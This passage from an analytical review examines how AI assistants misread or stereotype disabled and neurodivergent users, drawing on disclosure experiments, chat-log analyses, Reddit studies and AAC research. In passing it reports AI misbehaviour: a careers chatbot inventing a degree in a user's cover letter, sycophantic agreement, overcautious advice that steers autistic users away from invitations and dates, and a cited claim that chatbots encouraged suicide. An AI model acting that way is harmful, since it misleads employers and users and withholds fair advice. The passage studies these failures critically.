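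These rates are averages over people who stutter to very different degrees. Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić (2026), in *Unheard in the Digital Age*, cite a 2023 study that found rates of up to 49 per cent for severe stuttering. The recognisers have changed since then, but the averages and the 49 per cent figure cover different groups, so comparing them doesn't show how much the recognisers have improved. None of these speech experiments tested human listeners on the same recordings. People might well understand more of the words, but they would not be neutral judges, since the research that Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić review finds that listeners often judge disfluent speakers to be less competent and less credible.

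Some developers now use a language model to correct the transcript. In *STEAMROLLER* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), several copies of GPT-4o propose corrections to a transcript of stuttered speech, and another copy decides when the text is good enough. A synthetic version of the speaker's voice then reads it out. With a small version of Whisper, the system lowered the error rate from 21.5 to 15.4 per cent. The larger Whisper in Toyin and colleagues' test reached a similar error rate without any correction, though the recordings and scoring differed. Xu and colleagues left out 128 of their 245 English recordings, conversations between children and adults, because the utterances were too short or fragmented, so the figures don't cover some of the speech the system is most likely to get wrong.

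The copy of GPT-4o that approves a correction has no way to tell what the speaker meant. It checks whether the text has stopped changing, makes sense in context and has the other copies' agreement. "The soldiers have lost" could pass all three checks even if the speaker meant something else. In interviews with 16 people who stutter, a third asked to see the original beside the repaired version, and the system now shows both. A speaker who reads both can catch a wrong word, but in a live conversation the synthetic voice may already have said it.

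## Experiments that tell the model about a disability

Telling an audio model a speaker's diagnosis did little to help it recognise their words, but disclosing a disability or diagnosis to an assistant can still change the advice it gives. Researchers have measured this effect by keeping the request the same and adding or removing a statement about the person. Most of this work concerns autism, with a little on ADHD, so it doesn't show what happens when someone discloses a stutter or aphasia.

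### From stereotype to either-or question

Some autistic people tell chatbots about their autism, hoping to get advice that suits them better. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested how this disclosure changes the advice. The researchers started from 12 stereotypes in earlier research, such as that autistic people are introverted, obsessive, dangerous or unusually honest. For each stereotype, they wrote a dilemma with two reasonable options, one of which would suit someone who fitted the stereotype. In the dilemma for introversion, a tired employee asks whether to join colleagues for drinks or politely decline and rest. Six language models then each wrote 20 variations of every dilemma, which gave 120 versions per stereotype.

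Before mentioning autism, the researchers checked that the dilemmas worked by adding self-descriptions such as "introverted" or "shy" to some prompts and opposites such as "outgoing" to others. The advice changed in 64 of the 72 combinations of stereotype and model. Many bias studies don't include this check, so researchers who find a difference between groups can only guess which stereotype caused it.

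The researchers then ran the same dilemmas with and without a statement such as "I am autistic", which they phrased in five ways. Each model answered every version ten times per condition and had to choose option A or B. With the self-descriptions included, this produced about 345,000 answers. Finally, the researchers checked whether the dilemmas where "introverted" changed the answers most were also the ones where "autistic" did, as expected if the model treats the two words alike.

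The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-V3. None is newer than spring 2025, so the figures may not hold for current assistants.

### How the advice changed

The largest shifts concerned social invitations. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining in 15.5 per cent of answers when the user disclosed nothing and in about 74 per cent when the user disclosed autism. The counts that Wohn and colleagues published give these percentages of answers advising the user to decline:

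| Model | Nothing stated | Extroverted | Introverted | Autistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.2 | 13.8 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.3 | 19.8 | 54.2 | 76.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 15.5 | 5.2 | 56.3 | 74.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 39.6 | 28.1 | 50.2 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 44.2 | 27.8 | 54.8 | 74.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.7 | 17.1 | 40.9 | 61.3 |

In five of the six models, the word "autistic" produced more advice to stay away than "introverted" and its synonyms did. In Gemini the two had exactly the same effect.

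Disclosure also made the models favour familiar choices. When the user had to choose between an old favourite and something new, such as a film, Llama recommended the favourite in 24 per cent of answers without disclosure and 79 per cent with it. The share of Llama's answers that advised going on a date fell from 51 to 31 per cent. Four other models also advised dating less often, with smaller drops, while Gemini hardly changed.

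The paper divides each shift by the larger of the two rates, which can make a large change look modest. Gemini's advice to choose the favourite rose from 64 to 95 per cent, which scores only 0.33 on this measure. The same change, measured as the fall in its advice to try something new from 36 to 5 per cent, would score 0.86. The raw percentages are a better guide because the size of the change in percentage points is the same whichever answer is counted.

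Wohn and colleagues conclude that disclosure steers autistic users towards avoidance. Their results on invitations, dates and new experiences support this, but some others show the opposite. When users disclosed autism, GPT-4o mini was more likely to tell them to ask a colleague to stop an annoying habit (80 per cent, up from 71) and to push for an unusual idea in a group project (82 per cent, up from 70). Disclosure had almost no effect on whether models told users to give up on an intellectually difficult problem, so there is no sign here that the models treated autistic users as less intelligent.

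The result for the "dangerous" stereotype is also open to doubt. Most models became less likely to tell autistic users to confront someone who had wronged them, and the paper lists this among the stereotypes that surfaced. But DeepSeek advised confrontation more often to users who called themselves dangerous or violent (69 per cent) than to those who called themselves calm (62 per cent). If it treated autistic users as dangerous, its rate for them should have risen, but it fell from 67 to 57 per cent. General caution explains the fall better, and the paper says that stereotypes don't account for all the shifts.

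The experiment had no neutral comparison, such as a user who says she is left-handed, and it did not test other disabilities. Merely adding a sentence about the user probably didn't cause the shift on invitations, since "extroverted" shifted the advice the other way. But a user who disclosed epilepsy or deafness might also have received more cautious advice, so the shift may not be specific to autism.

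### Patronising or protective

Whether the shifts harm anyone depends partly on what autistic people want from advice. An autistic interviewer spoke with 11 autistic adults in the United States, aged 22 to 65. Participants saw charts of how disclosure had changed the models' choices, then pairs of full written answers to the same question, one with disclosure and one without.

The participants disagreed, sometimes about the same answer. After reading a model's advice that discouraged an autistic user from asking someone out, one woman was furious and said such advice "could have really negative effects on the person", while a younger man thought it made some sense. Another man said of the cautious advice in general, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." But one participant was glad not to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". Some people found the caution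 helpful in one situation and paternalistic in another.

They also disagreed about the tone. Several liked the more specific, practical steps that came with disclosure. The paper's title comes from a man who asked whether he was reading an advice column for Spock, the coldly logical alien in *Star Trek*. He also noticed that some answers praised neurotypical users for standing out but urged autistic users to blend in. In the larger experiment, only one of the six models, Claude, showed a similar pattern. When users asked whether to tell classmates a funny but rather personal story, Claude advised telling it 48 per cent of the time without disclosure and 32 per cent with it.

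Several participants became less critical when they read the model's reasons. One had assumed from a chart that the model was being condescending, then changed her mind after reading its explanation, which was about the user's comfort. She may have been right, but a model can write a considerate reason for either option, and that reason may not be what produced the choice. In everyday use, people see only one answer and its explanation, so they are likely to find the advice more reasonable than they would if they could see the pattern.

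Most participants would still disclose, and one planned to tell ChatGPT as soon as the interview ended. One suggested asking every question twice, with and without disclosure, but a single pair of answers would be an unreliable check. If GPT-4o mini's average rates applied to a particular invitation, the user would see the typical change, from "join" to "decline", only about 48 per cent of the time (0.63 × 0.77). The answers would be the same about 43 per cent of the time and change in the opposite direction about 9 per cent.

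With eleven participants, the study can show that autistic adults disagree about such advice, but not how many hold each view. Two participants had never used a chatbot, and the researchers chose the examples that participants saw. Participants also found the forced choice between two options unrealistic, since a real assistant could suggest going for half an hour.

### What naming a neurotype does without further instructions

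Gupta and Buryi (2026), in *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, tested two newer models, GPT-5's chat version and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and let them write full answers. Their benchmark, NDBench, puts the disclosure in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. The first condition had no system prompt. The second had one that described the user as autistic, dyslexic, having ADHD, or having both autism and ADHD. The third added explicit instructions to structure answers, break tasks into steps, acknowledge the user's experience before giving advice, and never advise the user to seem normal. Testing both models on 24 questions, with four user profiles and three conditions, gave 576 answers.

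With the profile alone, the answers had about 1.6 more headings, and hedges such as "maybe" and "perhaps" fell from about two per answer to less than 0.5. The answers were also less effusive, though they contained more emojis. The explicit instructions made them longer still and added more detail to each step. But the profile gave the user's traits and preferred format, level of detail and tone as well as a diagnosis, so the model may have been following those preferences rather than reacting to the word "autistic".

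The profile did not reduce advice to mask. Masking means hiding neurodivergent traits to pass as neurotypical, and research that Gupta and Buryi cite links it to psychological distress. Six of the questions invited such advice. In one, the user's boss keeps telling them to "read the room", and they ask how to force themselves to act more normal. Two language models scored every answer from 0 to 4 for how far it encouraged masking. Across all the questions, Claude's average was 0.56 without a system prompt, 0.58 with the profile and 0.31 with the instructions. GPT's averages were 0.78, 0.76 and 0.50. Another passage of the paper gives the averages with the instructions as 0.29 and 0.40, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but both sets show a clear drop only when the instructions were added.

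This is good evidence that the models can follow an instruction not to recommend masking, and that a profile alone doesn't stop them from recommending it. It is unclear whether users are better off, since no neurodivergent person rated the answers. With the instructions, both models told the worker with the difficult boss that acting normal was not the goal, and offered to help decode what the boss wanted. Some people would welcome this, but someone who has already decided that they must mask to keep their job might feel that the assistant was correcting a decision it knew little about.

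NDBench also had two models judge whether the answers were infantilising, stereotyped or pathologising, which were the interviewees' main complaints in the study by Wohn and colleagues. The judges agreed too little for their scores to be usable, and on infantilising language they disagreed more than chance would predict. Gupta and Buryi nevertheless take the low scores as evidence that language models are not broadly patronising towards neurodivergent users. The scores are too unreliable to support that conclusion. Both judges also came from the same class of models as the ones under test, and might share their blind spots.

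### Who has to improve their communication

Disclosure can also affect how a model judges a conversation between people, as when someone pastes in an argument with their partner and asks who was wrong. In *Investigating Normative Bias in AI-mediated Cross-neurotype Communication*, Haroon, Haroon and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to judge 300 two-line dialogues in which the second speaker is direct or literal. GPT-4o drafted the dialogues, and three autistic people, one of them a co-author, revised them. In one, the first speaker says, "His words cut like a knife," and the second asks, "Is anyone bleeding?" The model had to decide who needed to improve their communication, and its options included "both" and "neither."

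The table gives the percentage of dialogues in which it named only the direct or literal speaker:

| Added to the prompt | Indirect request | Figure of speech | Blunt reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69 | 76 | 77 |
| One speaker is autistic | 46 | 44 | 70 |
| Take a neurodiversity-informed stance | 37 | 9 | 60 |
| Both statements | 12 | 1 | 53 |

Mentioning autism made the model less critical, although the change for blunt replies was small enough to be due to chance. Asking the model to take a neurodiversity-informed stance, which treats differences such as autism as normal variation, had a larger effect.

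Without added context, GPT-4o sometimes accused the literal speaker of sarcasm or "purposeful deflection". It attributed to the speaker a meaning they may never have intended, as the chef did with Amia in Peet's example. It is less clear that this is an injustice in Peet's sense, because the model seems to have assumed that everyone understands common idioms, rather than relied on a stereotype about this speaker.

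The bluntness figures need more caution. One blunt speaker tells a friend who plans to take up photography that the friend's painting phase didn't last and that they shouldn't get their hopes up. Many autistic people might find that hurtful too. The study did not ask people to judge the same dialogues, so it can't show how many of the model's criticisms were unfair.

The model almost never chose "both" or the first speaker, whatever the prompt contained. When the prompt gave more context, the model usually switched from blaming the literal speaker, Speaker 2, to blaming neither. Milton's double empathy problem suggests instead that the two people misunderstood each other and that the first could have spoken more plainly. "Neither" is a kinder answer than "Speaker 2", but it doesn't help the two people avoid another misunderstanding the next time one of them uses an idiom.

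Haroon and colleagues argue that these judgements amount to both of Fricker's injustices. The case for testimonial injustice is weak, because the model was judging manners and clarity, not the credibility of anyone's report of a fact. There is a better case for a hermeneutical failure, but GPT-4o already had the concept that they suggest it lacked. After two sentences were added, it described directness as a "different, yet valid" way of communicating. It didn't apply that idea by default, as with the word "stimming" in Callum's email.

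In a second experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o write 50 conversations between partners in conflict, then choose one partner to be autistic and revise the conversation accordingly. The model tended to portray the autistic partner as rigid, unempathetic and apologetic. In one conversation, it attributed a broken laptop to the autistic partner's impulsive reaction to overwhelming feelings. The task invited stereotypes because it required the model to change something to reflect autism, but the results are still informative because the changes so often made the autistic partner responsible for the conflict.

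### Two small studies of ADHD

Two bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology looked for hermeneutical injustice in what GPT-4o writes about ADHD. In *Unheard and Misunderstood*, Zhang (2025) asked the model for first-person accounts by six invented people and compared them with Reddit posts by people who have ADHD. A 45-year-old on Reddit describes asking for an assessment for ten years and is still angry at having been left to suffer. The model's 52-year-old narrator finds a late diagnosis "bittersweet" and is hopeful about the future. The Reddit writer blames problems at work on colleagues who make false complaints, while the model's narrator blames them on a wandering mind.

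Zhang did not ask the model for accounts by people without ADHD, so this striking contrast may not be specific to ADHD. The model may turn any hardship into a story of personal growth. People who post on Reddit may also be angrier than most, and Zhang selected posts for their narrative depth. The model was also inventing stories, so it did not flatten anyone's actual account.

In *Prompt Engineering for Hermeneutical Justice in LLMs*, Sankara Subramanian Lakshmi (2025) asked seven young adults with ADHD to rate answers to questions such as why many adults with ADHD struggle to keep a job. On a five-point scale, answers to plain prompts received a median rating of 4 for clarity, fit with experience and tone, but only 2 for recognising barriers outside the person, such as inflexible schools. Telling the model to answer as a slow, thoughtful person raised the rating for recognising barriers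 to 4. This evidence is close to anecdotal because there were only seven raters, spread over three questions.

Both theses nevertheless found that GPT-4o more readily attributed difficulties to something wrong with the person than to their surroundings. Haroon and colleagues found the same tendency when GPT-4o judged conversations. All three studies used only GPT-4o, which has since been replaced by several generations of newer models.

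### Stereotype or reasonable adjustment

People disclose a disability because they want the answer to take it into account, so a difference in advice is not automatically a bias. Wohn and colleagues point out that ignoring the disclosure would be strange or even dismissive. If crowded bars exhaust many autistic people, a good adviser will give that some weight. But this kind of personalisation is hard to tell from stereotyping when both produce the same advice.

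The table of invitations allows a partial test. Suppose a model used the word "autistic" only as a clue to whether the user was introverted. If it took a share *p* of autistic people to be introverted and the rest to be extroverted, its rate of advising them to decline should be a weighted average:

rate for autistic = *p* × rate for introverted + (1 − *p*) × rate for extroverted.

For GPT-4o mini this is *p* × 54.2 + (1 − *p*) × 19.8. The result cannot exceed 54.2 per cent, even if the model treats every autistic person as introverted (*p* = 1), but the actual rate was 76.8 per cent. The actual rate also exceeded the formula's maximum for the other four models in which "autistic" had the larger effect. Gemini's rate equals the formula's result when *p* is 1.

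So in most of the models, the stereotype of introversion doesn't fully explain the label's effect. The rest could be a reasonable adjustment, since noise or the strain of masking all day might give a tired autistic person reasons to go home that an introvert doesn't have. It could also come from a tendency to treat disabled people as fragile. Wohn and colleagues suggest a third possibility, a form of sycophancy in which the model gives the advice an autistic person might be expected to want to hear. The model would then be agreeing with a view the user had not expressed.

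We can't decide between these explanations because nobody knows how often autistic people who ask such questions are better off staying at home. Users are unlikely to learn this from their own experience either. Bad advice to go to a party becomes obvious that evening, but someone wrongly advised to stay at home may never learn what they missed, so an overcautious assistant could keep seeming helpful for a long time.

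Even an accurate average would be weaker evidence about a person than what that person says. Many of the invented users in the experiment said they were tired and unsure, and a general fact about autism may reasonably decide the advice when the other reasons are evenly balanced. Relying on that fact is harder to defend when the user has said something that answers the question. One interviewee suggested describing relevant traits instead of giving a diagnosis, which would at least direct the model to the person's own account. Others wanted settings to give them more control over how an assistant uses such information.

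None of these experiments directly tested whether a label outweighs what users say about themselves. Wohn and colleagues tested "extroverted" and "autistic" separately but never together. Suppose a user wrote, "I'm autistic and very outgoing." If GPT-4o mini advised declining roughly 20 per cent of the time, about as often as it did for other outgoing people, the user's own description would have replaced the general assumption, as it should. If the rate stayed near 77 per cent, the model would be giving almost no weight to that description, probably because of the label. That result would be much closer to Fricker's identity-based credibility deficit than any of the shifts so far.

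## What disabled users report and what chat records show

Researchers invented almost all the users in the disclosure experiments, and invented users, unlike real ones, can't object when a model gets them wrong. Mentra, a job platform with more than 46,000 neurodivergent users, gave them a careers chatbot built on GPT-4 that offered advice, helped them prepare for interviews, and drafted cover letters and professional emails. It could draw on each user's profile, which listed work history, skills, interests, strengths and diagnosis. In *Understanding Human-AI Misalignment in LLM-Based Job-Seeking Support for Neurodivergent Users*, Hall, Ma and colleagues (2025) analysed 348 chat logs from 271 users, 60 per cent of them autistic, and interviewed 15 neurodivergent people.

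### A job coach that misdescribed people

Hall's team looked for chatbot answers that did not match users' values, goals or understanding of themselves, and sorted the mismatches into three kinds. One kind was a false or inauthentic account of the user's skills and experience. In one cover letter, the chatbot made up a bachelor's degree in graphic design and claimed skills the user did not have. Elsewhere it used stock phrases such as "quick learner" and "thrives in fast-paced environments". Participants found these phrases alienating because they describe the kind of workplace that neurodivergent users avoid.

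The invented degree may have had nothing to do with disability, since GPT-4 sometimes made things up for anybody and the study had no neurotypical job-seekers for comparison. The stock phrases are a better example, although the chatbot would probably have offered them to anybody too. "Thrives in fast-paced environments" may be harmless padding for a neurotypical applicant, but it is false for someone who wants quiet, predictable work, and an employer may act on it. The applicant then has to answer for a claim she never made, which is one of the harms Peet describes.

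The chatbot also missed preferences that users' profiles suggested but users had not stated, such as for freelance work or workplaces without a hierarchy. It is debatable how far this was a fault, because a history of freelance jobs may mean that someone likes freelancing or that no employer would hire them permanently. An assistant that guessed from a user's diagnosis instead could rely on the stereotypes that Wohn and colleagues tested.

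The remaining kind of misalignment arose when users were unsure of their goals or of what the chatbot could do. When they sent vague or distressed messages, it gave generic advice instead of asking what they meant. This finding is closest to Noreen's case, since "was before though" also needed a clarifying question.

Only users who knew more about AI could steer the chatbot towards better answers with explicit instructions. Many of the others lacked the confidence to correct it, and some blamed themselves for its mistakes. So some people may have no fair chance to correct a system that anyone can correct in principle.

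Chat logs record exactly what the chatbot wrote, which users may misremember, but not what happened afterwards. The 348 logs come from 271 people, so at most 77 people can have returned for a second conversation, and at least 194 appear only once. Some of those who appear once may have got the letter they needed, and others may have given up.

Blind and low-vision job-seekers make similar complaints in *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026). One participant kept seeing advertisements for social work, apparently because of an old degree, and sometimes for nursing. The job site Indeed also recommended inaccessible jobs. Blindness doesn't usually change how people write, so a system can misdescribe disabled people without misreading their writing style. A sighted person with the same degree might also get the social work advertisements, but the inaccessible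 jobs are a problem only for the disabled user.

### "Very neurotypical" answers

People complain more freely when they talk among themselves. In *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens*, Carik, Ping and colleagues (2025) searched 61 Reddit communities for discussions of AI between November 2022 and January 2024. They kept the 27 with enough material, which covered autism, ADHD, social anxiety and dyslexia, and coded 1,653 posts, comments and replies.

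Each group wrote most about a different use. In the autism communities, 35 per cent of entries were about communicating with other people, such as interpreting a social situation or finding the right tone for an email. In the social anxiety communities, 34 per cent were about emotional well-being. People with ADHD wrote most about getting through work (26 per cent), such as having a long document summarised or a daunting task broken into steps. Dyslexic people wrote most about learning (20 per cent).

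The complaint closest to epistemic injustice is that the answers are too neurotypical. One user with ADHD found ChatGPT's output "very neurotypical" and had to reword requests many times before it captured their thinking. Another blamed training data that reflects the majority's point of view. An autistic user who asked ChatGPT for help finding words was irritated that it sometimes replied with standard warnings about inappropriate ways to discuss autism, which are probably meant to protect autistic people.

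Such complaints were rare. Multiplying the shares that Carik and colleagues published gives these percentages of all entries:

| What the entry described | Autism | Social anxiety | ADHD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A listener that does not judge | 8.3 | 13.0 | 1.3 |
| Text that lacks the user's own voice | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Neurotypical bias in the answers | 1.3 | almost none | 1.7 |

In the autism communities, praise for assistants as non-judgemental listeners was about six times as common as complaints of neurotypical bias, but this was not so in the ADHD communities. These figures count what people chose to write about, not how often an assistant misread someone, and one person may have written several entries. Carik and colleagues paraphrased every quotation to protect privacy, and none of the researchers identifies as neurodivergent, so the exact wording is weak evidence. The models that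 users discussed are now very old.

Users had worked around some of the problems. One person with ADHD shared a prompt that has ChatGPT ask for the day's tasks and put the easiest first to build momentum. An autistic user built a version of ChatGPT that rewrites an employer's instructions in plain language, removing hints or spelling them out. These workarounds suggest that the models could already do much of what people wanted, but disabled users had to adapt the product themselves, often by trial and error.

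The advice to ask people what they mean may not work for everyone. Many popular prompts tell ChatGPT to act as a life coach and keep asking detailed questions. An autistic user wrote a different version, explaining that their mind goes blank when anyone asks them questions. This person might have been unable to answer the kind of question that would have kept Noreen's fact from being lost. An assistant could instead offer its interpretation for the user to accept or reject, although this would help little if the user lacked the confidence to correct it.

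Some dyslexic users disagreed that polished text takes something from them. One asked what the point was of having a voice in writing "if it is full of errors". For that user, standard spelling helped readers follow their ideas.

### Having ChatGPT "humanize my words"

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, examined a larger and more recent body of posts. They collected 3,984 from Reddit, X and Tumblr, dated between January 2023 and September 2025, that discussed both ChatGPT and autism. GPT-4o mini filtered out irrelevant posts, and two researchers checked a sample of 162. The first author then coded the benefits and risks that self-identified autistic users described. The table sets related ones side by side:

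| Benefit | Codes | Related risk | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating between autistic and neurotypical styles | 86 | Masking that replaces the user's own voice | 16 |
| Starting, planning and organising tasks | 58 | – | – |
| Recognising and describing their own autism | 50 | Agreement that reinforces delusions | 18 |
| Emotional support without judgement | 45 | – | – |
| – | – | Conflict with the user's ethical principles | 16 |

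That makes 239 codes for benefits and 50 for risks. Each code records that someone mentioned a benefit or risk, regardless of how important it was, and one person's dependence on ChatGPT might matter more than ten people writing emails faster. The ratio therefore doesn't show that benefits outweigh risks by nearly five to one.

The title comes from a user who has ChatGPT "humanize" their written messages so that they sound "less like an AI". Another user described using ChatGPT for a work email. Their first impulse was to point out that they had contacted a colleague three times in a week and got only a vague "later" while their own users were furious. In ChatGPT's version, as quoted, the writer says that their part of the system is working correctly and asks the colleague to take the lead on fixing the problem.

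The new email is probably more likely to get a reply, and the user was pleased with it. But the quoted part leaves out the three earlier requests and the angry users. If the rest left them out too, the colleague would not learn how urgent the matter was. Unlike Callum, the user wanted a change of tone and saw both versions, so any loss was at least partly the user's choice.

People who choose to use an AI assistant can come to depend on it. One user came to need ChatGPT for every email, until it seemed that "computer algorithms" were dealing with people on their behalf, which they called the "ultimate masking". Ma and colleagues also quote a user who finds it refreshing not to have to mask with an AI, because it takes no offence at matter-of-fact replies. So the same product can spare someone from masking while they talk to it and help them mask more thoroughly with other people.

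Interviews suggest that this use is not unusual. For *Navigating Neurodivergence with AI Chatbots*, Giri, Brady and Marathe (2026) interviewed 23 neurodivergent adults in the United States, mostly with ADHD or autism, and 12 described AI as a tool for masking. The same result from a random sample of 23 would be compatible with a true share of about 33 to 71 per cent. But these participants were young, comfortable with technology and already using chatbots, so the share among neurodivergent people in general could lie outside that range.

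### A better listener than people

Many users say that an assistant is more patient and easier to talk to than the people they know. These reports from the people whom epistemic injustice is supposed to harm are the most important evidence against the charge. An autistic user in the Reddit study felt "huge relief" that ChatGPT did not misunderstand their direct questions. A user with ADHD had seen three therapists who left them feeling like a "broken alien", and thought ChatGPT was much better than a bad therapist. Others could ask the same thing many times without embarrassment, or talk through a crisis without overburdening the people they love.

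Some users report good results with the kinds of message that assistants might be expected to handle badly. One autistic user typed, "at public pool, overwhelmed. I'm autistic. Help", a message as clipped as any of Noreen's, and wrote afterwards that the assistant had helped. Another puts "the rambles of my autistic brain" into ChatGPT, which "makes it make sense". These are single cases, as are most of the published complaints.

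Even a flawed assistant can serve a disabled user better than the people available to listen to her. Neurotypical people often mistake an autistic person's plain question for criticism, and an assistant that simply answers the question avoids this mistake. Someone who expects a doctor to be irritated may also tell an assistant things she would never try to tell the doctor.

Feeling understood is still weaker evidence than it seems that the assistant understood. Noreen got a line of sympathy after each of her first five messages. If she had stopped there, she might reasonably have felt heard, with no sign that the assistant was about to blame the dose. An assistant can be patient and warm while misunderstanding what a user says, and the misreadings Peet describes do the most damage when neither side notices them.

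How much the feeling proves depends on what the user can check. The person at the pool is the best judge of whether the reply calmed them. Someone who reads a tidy version of her own rambling can compare it with what she meant, though an omission is easier to miss than a false statement. Users who ask why a colleague behaved oddly, or whether a message is manipulative, can't check the answer this way. The assistant has only their account of the other person, and a plausible explanation will feel like insight even if it is false.

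The same problem arises when people ask ChatGPT about themselves. One user worked through a questionnaire that ChatGPT had written from the diagnostic criteria and concluded "without a shadow of a doubt" that they were autistic. Another first learned from ChatGPT that they might be autistic, and a professional confirmed it a year later. Both may be right, but only the second had outside confirmation. Several users pointed out that sycophancy makes such confirmation more important, and one warned others that ChatGPT "is coded to agree with you".

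Ma and colleagues give autistic users less credit than their evidence supports when they attribute the danger to these users' "inability to distinguish between emotional validation and factual confirmation". The warnings they quote come from autistic people who had drawn that distinction, and the study had no non-autistic users for comparison. Many non-autistic people also mistake agreement for confirmation.

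In an earlier experiment that Carik and colleagues cite, eleven autistic people asked a GPT-4 chatbot and a disguised human about their own social difficulties at work. They strongly preferred the chatbot, but a coach who supports autistic job-seekers thought some of its advice was questionable. The coach may have spotted real mistakes, or may have expected more conformity to office norms than the participants wanted. Neither the participants' preference nor the coach's criticism shows whether the advice worked.

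A warm reply can also make a user feel unheard. The unsigned blog post *Chat feels like the most exhausting neurotypical conversation* complains that an assistant may take a complex question as a sign that the user is overwhelmed, then offer reassurance and a short summary that misses the point. This is one person's view, but it shows that a reply that comforts one neurodivergent user can seem patronising to another who wanted detail.

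### People whom the posts leave out

Posts about ChatGPT come mainly from people who still use it and can write about it. People who gave up after a few failed messages may never have posted about it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the people whose posts they studied were probably fluent and comfortable with technology, and that they could not verify anyone's autism or rule out posts that AI had written or edited. Neither study of posts covered aphasia, stuttering or dysarthria. People with severe aphasia, whom an assistant is especially likely to misread, are among the least likely to post a clear complaint about it.

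Software may supply some of the words an assistant receives from people who use AAC, so whether the words are the user's own is a more basic question than whether the assistant has understood them. According to *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026), AAC users and practitioners worry that AI makes different people's output sound alike and blurs the line between the user's words and the system's. The paper also describes evidence that AI writing tools can shift a text's meaning, as well as its style, towards what is typical. It proposes that agency in conversation means taking part on time, remaining the author of one's words, and being recognisable as oneself, aims that conflict when typing is slow.

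Suppose an AAC user types two words a minute, and a friend invites her to a party. She would need three minutes to type "I would rather see you alone", but she could choose the predicted reply "That sounds great" with one selection. If she chooses the prediction, her friend will reasonably take it as her answer, though she may have chosen it only because she was tired. The system would record it as a successful prediction.

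In *Techno-ethics, AI and AAC*, Moulam (2026), who uses AAC herself, warns that AI could give more vulnerable users responses they "would not have chosen themselves". She adds that a supplier might replace a model made for AAC users with a mainstream one that predicts disabled people's words less well, so that they have to spell out more of what they want to say. The extra effort would then fall on the sentences that most people don't write. She also worries that people whose AI-made voice needs a subscription or an internet connection could be left without speech if they lose either. Moulam presents these as risks that developers should guard against and doesn't report how often they occur.

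Training a model on the user's own speech might help. *I, Robot?* (2025) describes how its lead author, a full-time AAC user, collected seven months of his own speech data. His team trained a language model on it, and he used the resulting app as his main device for three months. The team studied, among other things, how far such a model reflects its user's identity. He is unusually well placed to notice when it produces a sentence he would never say. But he is one person, and he had the skills and colleagues to build the system. A model of past speech may also be least useful when someone wants to say something new.

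### Autistic people who reject therapy chatbots

Some autistic people object to talking machines regardless of how well the machines work. The board of Autistics for Autistics (A4A Ontario), a Canadian self-advocacy group, opposes chatbots in autism therapy, mainly because "people need people" (*Canada's Autistic Self-advocacy Organization Opposes AI Chatbots (Agents) in Autism Therapy*, 2026). The board describes therapy for children as young as three in which a talking toy plays with the child while the therapist watches on monitors in another room. It also cites chatbots that have encouraged desperate people to kill themselves, and accuses therapy centres of using the technology to save money.

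The statement gives no figures for how common any of this is and no evidence for its claims about motive. It objects to the loss of human company, so the objection would stand even if the chatbots understood every word. It also shows that neurodivergent people disagree about having assistants as listeners. Adults on Reddit choose to talk to ChatGPT and can stop, but a three-year-old hasn't chosen the toy and can't easily explain what is wrong with it.

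Some users share part of the worry. Eight of the 23 people Giri and colleagues interviewed used AI in place of human contact, in some cases to avoid burdening friends. An autistic Reddit user planned to set limits so that ChatGPT would not replace real friends. Others had no friends to replace and said ChatGPT made them less lonely. The board's advice to seek out people may be right for them but hard to follow.

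### The worry about public consultations

A user can read a drafted email before anyone else does, but people who answer a government consultation usually never see how officials summarise their replies. On Special Needs Jungle, a British website about special educational needs and disabilities (SEND), *Could using AI to filter Government consultation responses lead to "algorithmic silencing"?* (Tirraoro, 2026) presents the worry of a mother with ADHD that AI filtering could leave out what neurodivergent people say. The concern is plausible, because software that sorts replies by theme could classify a parent's answer by its digressions if the main point comes in the last line. However, nobody appears to have documented a case in which AI analysis lost a neurodivergent person's response.

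Public consultations already miss much of what people have to say. Pluquailec et al. interviewed 21 parents during an earlier consultation on special educational needs and disabilities (SEND) and found that inaccessible documents and a lack of direct contact kept people from taking part. In 2025 Ofsted, England's schools inspectorate, asked the public 102 open-ended questions about changes to inspections. Schools Week later reported that most of the responses had not been coded and that Ofsted had published only a narrative summary. A tool that processed every response might miss less than officials who code only some of them, even if it handled unusual responses worse than others.

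The government accepts non-written as well as written responses on the current SEND reforms, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Special Educational Needs*. People who find writing hard should therefore be able to take part. But if software transcribes the recordings, it could distort what people with unclear speech meant before anyone sorts the responses by theme.

Some consultation tools let people check the result. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, which records small groups, identifies themes, and can produce an analysis while the participants are still in the room to challenge it. That would help a parent who notices at once that the analysis has missed her point, but a participant who types 2 words a minute would need the organisers to wait while she typed her response.

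## Evidence on whether users blame themselves

Some of the neurodivergent job-seekers who used Mentra's chatbot blamed themselves for its mistakes, which is called self-attribution of blame. If this is common, many failures will go unreported, because people who think they explained themselves badly see no reason to complain.

One failure may lead to the next. Suppose the assistant gets the order of Noreen's symptoms wrong, and its summary hides the mistake. She senses that something is off and concludes that she explained it badly. Next time she leaves things out, or copies the standard style that seems to work better with the assistant. Earlier experiments show that assistants misread people, but each of the later steps needs its own evidence. Most of the evidence on those steps comes from speakers of minority dialects, older people or the general public, and most of it concerns voice assistants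 simpler than today's.

### Whether a fluent reply hides the failure

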